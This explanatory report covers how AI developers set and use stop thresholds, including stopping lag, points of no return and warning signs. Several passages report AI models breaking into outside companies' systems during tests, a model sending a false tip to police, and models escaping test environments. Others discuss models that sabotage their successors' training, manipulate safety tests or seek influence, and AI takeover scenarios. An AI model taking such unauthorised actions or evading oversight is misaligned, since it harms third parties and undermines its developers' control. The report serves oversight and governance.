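# When to Pause or Abandon a High-Stakes AI Deployment or Scale-Up: Setting and Using Stop Thresholds

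## What it means to pause, reverse or abandon an AI project

A stop threshold is a condition, set in advance, that calls for pausing, reversing or abandoning a project if it is met. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems began publishing such conditions in 2023, as part of wider policies on dangerous models. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, had both halted some of their training after their models took unauthorised actions, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

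An AI project usually goes ahead in a series of steps rather than through a single decision. Each step either makes the model more capable or makes it available to more people. The step a project has reached determines what its developer can still stop and what stopping would achieve.

### The stages of escalation

Capability escalation means training a more capable model, or giving an existing one more autonomy, access or computing power. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network enormous amounts of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

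The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from this kind of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A government that monitored only the size of pretraining runs would therefore miss much of the increase in capability.

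Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the practice, treats it as a key source of both benefit and risk. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define internal deployment by the work the model does. They count a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even when outsiders can use it too. They are concerned that a model with hidden faults, or one that an attacker has compromised, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data, even if nobody outside the company uses it.

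A restricted release gives only selected customers access. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 to some cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow and no access for users on the free and cheapest plans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A general release opens the system to anyone who signs up, but the developer still keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Publishing the weights ends that control, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

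Developers do not always take all of these steps or take them in order. Many never publish weights, and training often continues on a model that is already in use.

### Three ways of stopping

A pause halts a named activity, such as training or release, with the possibility of resuming. A rollback withdraws a released system or returns its users to an earlier version. Abandonment ends a project or release with no plan to resume it. Developers can do something similar to a rollback during training by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model's weights.

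| Stage | Pause | Rollback | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Halt the run and keep the saved weights | Go back to an earlier saved copy | End the run and drop the model |
| Reinforcement learning | Halt the run, or only the tasks that let the model execute code or reach the internet | Discard the recent training and restore an earlier copy | Give up this line of training, perhaps keeping the pretrained model |
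| Internal deployment | Suspend access for staff and automated agents | Put the previous model back to work and check what the newer one produced | Bar the model from internal use for good |
| Restricted release | Admit no more customers, or suspend those already admitted | Return those customers to the previous version | Cancel the wider release and end the trial |
| General release | Close new sign-ups or switch off a risky feature | Return all users to the previous version | Retire the system permanently |
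| Publication of the weights | Delay publication | Impossible for copies that others have downloaded | Decide never to publish |

The word "named" in the definition of a pause matters because a lab can stop one activity while continuing others. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A headline saying that a lab "paused training" may therefore describe a broad halt or a narrow one, so it helps to ask which activities stopped and which continued.

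Rollback has a different weakness, which is that it removes the model but doesn't undo what the model has already done. If a new system has spent a month writing a company's code, reinstating the old system leaves that code in place. Developers can't roll back a model at all once they have published its weights, so any pause has to come before release. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in 2025 OpenAI put off an open-weight release for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, saying that it could not take the weights back afterwards. Although the delay was described as indefinite, it was a pause and not an abandonment, since OpenAI published two open-weight models later that year.

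### What makes an escalation committed

An escalation is committed when the developer could technically stop but would lose a lot by doing so. The most obvious reason is money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies are putting hundreds of billions into the infrastructure behind such systems. Money already spent is gone whether or not the project continues, so it is no reason to continue. Idle chips and delays do count, because the halt itself causes them. OpenAI acknowledged that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

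A developer may have given customers a launch date and investors a revenue forecast. If it breaks these promises, it faces refunds, lost contracts or a lower valuation. A sensible decision has to include these future costs, but the developer chose to take them on. It could have promised less, or made the launch date conditional on the results of safety tests.

Competition also makes it harder to pause. A company that halts alone may expect a competitor to take its customers and someone else to create the danger it feared anyway. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the news of a lab moving computing power to internal research could push competitors to speed up theirs.

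Rolling back a system already in use affects people who had no part in the decision. A company that has built its customer service on another firm's model, for example, cannot do without that model overnight. Labs can also depend on their own models. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. Withdrawing a model used this way slows the lab's own research, possibly including the research it needs to find out what went wrong.

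### Harm observed, capability measured, risk estimated

Stop thresholds differ in what someone has to observe before they apply. The simplest kind depends on losses, meaning harm already suffered, including incidents and near misses. OpenAI adopted such a rule after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Evidence from losses is hard to dispute, but it arrives late, and for a catastrophe that happens only once, it arrives too late to be useful.

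A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do, which serves as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains several. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing internal activities with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. The threshold allowed the company to act without waiting for an attack by Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The model's restricted release began less than four weeks later, so crossing a capability threshold evidently need not end a project. Most company policies require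 stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, and require a halt only if those safeguards are missing.

The third kind, a risk threshold, is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to what society cares about. But AI developers lack the long records and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than the amount of computing power used in training. It would use computing power only as a first filter.

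That seems right as a description of what developers can measure today, but they can learn little from a capability test about who will have access to the model or how good its safeguards are. Two companies could get the same score and face very different risks, and a threshold based only on capability would treat them alike.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Developers set out these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. A typical framework names the dangers the company tests for, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It sets capability levels for each danger and lists the safeguards needed at each level. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the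 "Critical" level.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Nvidia had them only for development. Companies also revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

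Much of this goes back to a summit in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

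Under the promise, a company may continue development after a model breaches the limits, as long as it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back down. The company also sets the limits itself, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach as the science develops. Some of the press overstated the promise. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that the companies would stop development if a model breached the limits. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected at the time that evaluations are meaningless without a regulator who can block a release.

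Still, outsiders could check whether signatories published a framework by the next summit, in France, as they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had agreed to the commitments without publishing one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Governments made a looser promise in Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In the United States, the approach remains voluntary. A pledge that six large companies signed at the White House in September 2026 focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

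### The two errors

Wherever a developer sets its threshold, it can stop a safe project or continue a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the same difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lead to useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 AI projects take a safety test and ten of them are dangerous. A strict pass mark stops nine of the dangerous projects, but also 30 of the 90 safe ones. A lenient mark stops only three safe projects, but catches just five dangerous ones. Moving from the strict mark to the lenient one therefore spares 27 safe projects a needless halt and lets four more dangerous projects through. No pass mark can eliminate both errors as long as some safe projects score worse than some dangerous ones.

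The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A needless halt immediately leaves chips idle and customers annoyed, and someone can measure the effects, whereas a dangerous project that continues looks like a safe one until it causes harm. A company that only reacts to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its thresholds over time.

How readily a project stops depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the teams must show that the alarm is false, so doubt favours stopping. If they had to show that the alarm was real, the same monitors and staff would produce fewer needless pauses but more missed breaches. The evidence needed also depends on the stage of the project. A mistaken pause delays a training run by some weeks, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken publication of weights, so evidence too weak to justify halting the run may be enough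 to justify keeping the weights private.

Only a better test reduces both errors at once. In one respect, testing is getting harder, because models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, which could hide a dangerous capability until after release. Better detection also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run.

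## Find the last point at which stopping still works

A stop threshold helps only if the project reaches it before the point of no return, after which stopping can no longer prevent the harm. That point may pass before anyone sees any damage. A developer has to work out where it lies and set the threshold well short of it, because noticing a danger, deciding what to do and shutting a system down all take time.

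### Why the point of no return comes before the harm

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast AI 2027, applied this idea to AI in 2020. He argued that the date to plan around is the day when people trying to reduce the risk of an AI takeover lose most of their ability to do so. That could come years before machines hold political power and give humans orders, which is what people tend to picture when they try to predict a takeover.

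Kokotajlo gave three examples of how the outcome could be more or less settled even though no AI has seized anything. A company might have a superhuman system that it keeps isolated because nobody knows how to make it safe, while competitors are about to build their own and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Or fairly weak AI systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but make public debate so partisan that no government takes warnings seriously.

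This planning advice is hard to fault, but it doesn't explain how to recognise the day. Kokotajlo accepted that influence might decline over several years, and that the process might already have begun. The gap between losing control and suffering the harm also depends on how fast AI improves. If systems went from human level to far beyond it within days, the two would happen almost together. The date differs between actors. A company that has published a model's weights can't stop them spreading, but a government may still be able to restrict the chips that run large numbers of copies.

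One way to look for this point is to work backwards from a particular harm. The developer lists the actions that would prevent it and what each action requires. A rollback, for example, requires control of every copy, an earlier version that still works, and users who can manage with that version. The developer can no longer roll back once any of these is lost.

Suppose a company hands its payroll to an AI agent in January. It lets the licence for its old software lapse in April, and in June it loses the last employee who understood the old process. In September the agent starts paying people the wrong amounts. The company can renew the licence in a day, but it can't quickly replace the employee's knowledge, so its last chance to switch back easily was in June, three months before anything went wrong.

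### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, stopping no longer works. Theft has the same result, but the developer doesn't choose when it happens and may not learn of it for months. Security therefore has to be in place before the model is worth stealing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of models able to help design new biological weapons protect those models even against well-resourced attackers, roughly at the fourth level of the research organisation RAND's security scale. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow it alone. It also narrowed its own security standard in May 2025, when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had excluded only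 highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

People disagree about how much is lost when one model's weights become public. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, keeping the weights private only delays access to that capability by some months. The delay may still be valuable because defenders can use it to repair software or prepare for misuse. But the possibility that a similar model is coming anyway weakens the case for treating every publication as a catastrophe, and the right threshold depends on what is already available.

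### Sabotage inside the lab

A model used inside the lab can corrupt its successors, and Anthropic's policy addresses this danger with a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The threshold applies once such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely in the future, in a way that nobody can reverse.

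This threshold can apply well before any harm, when nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate both its successor's training and the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe.

Anthropic adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. If engineers find that a model has tampered with training data, they can discard the data and train again. The point of no return therefore comes when nobody can detect the tampering any more, perhaps because the model built every tool for checking its work. A company can delay that point by keeping some checks that the suspect model has never influenced, such as older models, separate staff, and saved copies of code and data.

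The threshold has obvious weaknesses. It has no number, Anthropic itself judges what is plausible, and crossing it doesn't automatically bring a pause. Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in regular reports. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

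How close the danger is depends on how much work models do unsupervised, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes humans as still central to AI development. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers who have to step in that often get many chances to notice something odd. At Anthropic, staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.)

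### Work that people can no longer do

A developer may keep full control of a model and still be unable to withdraw it because too much depends on it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the extreme case, in which society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers would also be powerful enough to prevent a reversal.

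Today's dependence is much milder. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Those are large sacrifices, but they suggest that the teams could still manage without the agents, though slowly and with great difficulty.

The ability to go back to human work can decay before the automation is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a human skill once they expect AI to replace it. If trainees stop entering a profession today, the shortage of experienced people appears years later, when the AI system may already be indispensable.

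It is debatable whether dependence is ever final, since people can relearn skills and customers can switch AI companies. But switching does not help if the rival products share the fault, and retraining a profession takes longer than most emergencies allow.

### Slow loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Governments depend on taxes from workers, and companies depend on workers and customers, so both have to consider what those people want. If AI does the work, that pressure weakens. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

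Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, without any sudden jump in capability or any plot by machines. Rapid economic growth could hide the loss, because people might get richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrank. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics. In the story, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. Trends may therefore branch or reverse.

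This is a fair criticism of any straight-line forecast, but it doesn't show that the reaction would come in time. Much of people's power to react depends on their labour being needed, and that need is what is being lost. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the workers. If there is a point of no return, it probably lies near the moment when people can withdraw their labour and nobody in power minds. No single release takes society past that point, so a developer can't guard against it with a threshold for one model. Governments would have to track the combined effect of all releases.

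### Failures that spread faster than people respond

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a similar slow decline, in which people may never all agree that things have gone wrong. He then adds a faster ending. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence, and behave well for as long as that is the best way to get it. Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack knocks out a few, their failures push others into conditions they were never trained for, and the damage spreads faster than people can contain it.

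The last useful moment to act comes well before the shock, at the point beyond which unaided humans could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. Everything may still be working normally then. Small accidents might give a warning, but Christiano notes that a society which deals promptly with small failures may never see the medium-sized one that would have prompted it to act.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that influence-seeking systems will arise. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them. He sees some reason for hope because developers adjust models gradually, so they may get one that does roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But ordinary faults can also cause a cascade when automated systems depend on one another, so the case for keeping manual alternatives holds even if influence-seeking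 systems never arise.

### How much margin the stopping lag requires

The stopping lag is the time from the first sign of danger until the activity has stopped, covering detection, decision and execution. If training continues during the lag, the model keeps improving, so the threshold has to allow for that improvement.

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that stopping takes *T* months. A model with capability *C* at the first sign of danger will reach *C* × 2^(*T*/*d*) by the time the activity stops. If the point of no return is at capability *C*\*, the threshold must therefore be no higher than *C*\* divided by 2^(*T*/*d*), which is a safety margin of at least a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*).

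METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In the original trend, for 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The table gives the minimum margin at both speeds and at a hypothetical speed twice as fast as today's.

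| Stopping lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Six months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

Suppose the point of no return is a time horizon of 40 hours. At the current rate of progress, a developer that needs six weeks to stop must set its threshold at about 31 hours, one that needs three months at 22 hours, and one that needs six months at 13 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, so in this hypothetical case the two slower developers should already have begun to stop.

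Detecting that a model has crossed a threshold can take up much of the lag. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its capability tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A model that crossed a threshold just after one round of tests could in principle have gone unnoticed until the next. At today's speed, that delay alone would require a margin of 3.2. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead produces risk reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

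Outside checks also take time. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It was testing Anthropic's August 2026 statement that its models had not reached the company's own threshold for automated research, which can be met by AI making two years of progress in one. METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz reports. Eleven weeks at today's speed corresponds to a margin of about 1.6.

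Anthropic's early policy included a margin. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict with confidence how much margin remained. The sixfold buffer is not comparable to the numbers in the table, because it referred to the scale of training and not to the length of tasks.

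Shortening the lag often limits training less than widening the margin does. A developer that cuts its lag from six months to six weeks needs a margin of 1.3 instead of 3.2, so it can train considerably further before it has to stop. It can shorten the lag by testing models during training, settling in advance who decides, and practising the shutdown. OpenAI's 30-minute alarm rule shortens the decision for one kind of incident.

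### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes smooth growth, but developers improve their systems one model at a time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous leader's time horizon within two months, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would predict an increase of only about 1.5 times over that period. If one new model can take a developer from just below the threshold to twice that level, the margin has to cover the jump as well as the lag. For a three-month lag, this raises the margin from a factor of about 1.8 to about 3.6.

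Each model's time horizon is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which hardly affects the table. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than the entire margin for a three-month lag.

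The same proportional increase in task length may also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relation was close to what METR assumes, so the finding matters less for today's best models than for the history of the trend.

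The link between task length and danger is looser. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside AI companies. After Naam's adjustments, models doing real work reached 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's own figures for harder tasks are less bleak, since its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Still, a long time horizon on a benchmark evidently doesn't mean that a model can do a researcher's job.

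Thresholds based on benchmarks are not always too cautious. Much of the gap arises because real research is messier than benchmark tasks, which have clear answers. An attempt to break into a computer also either works or fails, so benchmarks may be a better guide to that danger than to research. Some harms also need little capability if the system has enough access. A mediocre agent with the password to a payment system can do more damage than a brilliant one without it, so a developer has to track what a system can access as well as how capable it is.

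The doubling time may shrink. If AI helps to build its successors, each generation arrives sooner and, as Rodriguez notes, leaves less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on the next. METR's best guess of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic has a range of 1.3 to 3 times and concerns tasks that are easy to measure. But halving the doubling time squares the required margin, which is why a six-month lag needs a margin of 10 in the last column of the table. A developer that set its margin a year ago can't assume that the margin is still wide enough.

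### When stopping is the greater danger

Airline pilots deal with a similar problem on every take-off. Before departure, the crew works out a decision speed, V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to brake and still stop on the runway. The aircraft must also be able to take off safely from that speed if an engine fails. If the pilot discovers a serious fault below V1, the pilot brakes. Above V1, the pilot normally takes off and deals with the fault in the air, because braking would probably send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

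The pilot must have started to brake by V1, so the decision has to come slightly earlier. American certification rules allow for this lag by adding the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1.

Some AI deployments have something like a plane's V1, the takeoff speed after which stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. If hospitals have come to rely on a system to assign beds and staff, switching it off overnight could hurt more patients than a minor software fault would. Withdrawing a model that security teams are using to repair flaws already known to attackers could leave those flaws open. It may then be safer to freeze the system's access, bring back the old process and withdraw the model in steps. The developer should work out before release how long this would take and include that time in the stopping lag.

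Training is different because a developer can save the weights and halt a run at almost any time without anything crashing. Halting costs money and delays the work, but that doesn't make it dangerous. Anthropic argues that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe by leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. That danger depends on what competitors do, not on how far the training run has gone.

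The comparison also fails after V1. Pilots continue the takeoff because engineers have shown that the aircraft can climb with a failed engine, circle and land. If the aircraft can't do this, the rule no longer holds. In March 2017, the crew of a charter jet at Willow Run airport in Michigan found after V1 that the nose would not lift, because wind had damaged the controls while the aircraft was parked. They braked and ran off the end of the runway, and all 116 people on board survived. American accident investigators judged that the crew was right to stop.

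Nobody has shown that an AI project with a serious unexplained fault can carry on safely. Being too late to prevent one harm is therefore a poor reason to continue, especially when stopping can still limit others. For example, a company can't recall a dangerous model it has published, but it can decide not to publish the next one.

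## Choose the warning signs: losses, lost support and exposure

A developer that has estimated its point of no return still has to notice when the project is nearing it. It can watch for losses, but these usually give the least warning of the worst harms, so it also needs to watch support and exposure. Support is the willingness of staff, users, investors, partners, the public and governments to back the project. Exposure is how much harm the system could do if it failed now, which depends on its users, its access rights, the processes that rely on it and any copies outside the developer's control.

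### Lessons from the study of war

An attacking army advances because it is stronger than the defender, but advancing uses up its strength. It can keep winning ground after it has become too weak to hold it. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called the moment when it becomes too weak the culminating point of the attack.

Clausewitz listed seven reasons why an attack loses strength. The army loses soldiers to battle and sickness, its effort slackens and its allies drop out. The other four come from the ground the army has gained. Troops have to occupy the new territory, besiege its fortresses and guard the roads behind them, while supplies and reinforcements have further to travel. These four are forms of what this section calls exposure, which grows because the attack is succeeding.

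Clausewitz thought that most attacks can only reach a point where the remaining troops are just strong enough to hold their position and wait for peace. If the army goes further, the enemy's reaction is usually much more violent than the original attack. Commanders easily go too far because they aim to take territory and are still taking it. Clausewitz had no formula for finding the point. He wrote that "often all hangs on the silken thread of imagination", because so many things affect the balance of strength that a commander has to rely on judgment.

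Unlike most attacking armies, an AI developer may get stronger as it advances, because success brings it money, staff and computing power. Clausewitz accepted that other gains could offset an attacker's losses, though he thought they rarely did so completely. His more useful point for AI is that gains have to be looked after. Each new customer or access right is something else that can go wrong and that the developer must deal with if it withdraws.

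In 1973, the American political scientist John Mueller put a number on the link between losses and support. He compared opinion polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam and found that support for both fell with the logarithm of American casualties. Each tenfold increase in casualties cost about 15 percentage points of support:

support ≈ *a* − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

Here *a* is a constant that sets the overall level. By this rule, an increase from 100 to 1,000 casualties lowers support as much as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000. Doubling the casualties lowers support by about 4.5 points at any stage of the war.

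Mueller later saw a similar pattern in Iraq. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, he explains that reluctant supporters turn against a war early, and the decline then slows because most of those left are committed. A government that waits for public opinion to force it out may therefore wait a long time, since opinion becomes less sensitive to casualties as they mount. Mueller also found that particular events made little difference to support. He attributed the louder protests against the Vietnam War mainly to a change of mind among left-wing intellectuals, because the wider public had reacted to Vietnam much as it had to Korea.

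In *Success Matters* (winter 2005–06), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler analysed polls on the Iraq war and argued that people tolerate casualties if they think the war is right and, above all, if they expect to win it. They disagreed that casualties more or less dictate support. In a published exchange with Gelpi and Reifler, Louis Klarevas objected that part of the analysis divided the war into artificial phases.

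The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, because heavy casualties can persuade people that a war is going badly. But they have different implications for AI. If expected success matters most, support may stay high while incidents accumulate, because success for an AI project means a more capable model, which can also do more damage. Nobody has shown that opinion about AI follows either pattern. Wars produce casualties every week, and newspapers count them, whereas AI incidents are rarer and often secret.

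### Losses warn late when harm is rare and large

Losses work well as a warning sign when harm is frequent and small. If a customer service system gives wrong refunds, the company gets new evidence every day and can stop the system when the error rate passes a limit, without having to predict anything.

A developer's past losses can greatly understate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose every release of an AI system causes minor faults costing 1 unit, and each release also has a 1% chance of a disaster costing 10,000. The average cost of a release is then 101, of which the disaster accounts for 100. But a developer that has made 20 releases still has an 82% chance of never having seen the disaster. If it hasn't, its records show an average cost of 1, about a hundredth of the true figure.

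More releases would eventually make the records accurate, but only by causing the disaster. The real situation is worse than the illustration because the chance of disaster changes from model to model. A good record with last year's models is only weak evidence about the safety of a more capable new one.

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they should give an earlier warning if somebody notices them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how long noticing them can take. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

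The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither the company running the tests nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the losses. Anthropic looked for them only because a competitor had suffered one of its own.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day it saw the first suspicious records. Its stopping lag was therefore about three months, almost all of which passed before it noticed the problem. Deciding faster would have achieved almost nothing, but a monitor that raised the alarm in April could have removed most of the lag. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since built a monitor that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly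 gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A search also misses incidents outside its scope. On 18 July, five days before the review began, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The review covered cybersecurity tests, but the tip came from a test that used randomly selected websites. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, stopped the testing process behind it, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

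The developer took 72 days to find the incident and another nine to report it. The harm was slight, because the police system had marked the tip as spam and investigators never received it. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that the department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The criticism was fair, because a developer that takes ten weeks to notice a harmless mistake on a public website may take as long to notice one that does harm.

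Other companies' losses also came to light late. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported an intrusion by its own model on 5 August. Several of the incidents happened in the spring, so listing them by date of announcement would wrongly suggest that AI models suddenly became dangerous in late July. Reports rose partly because companies had started to look.

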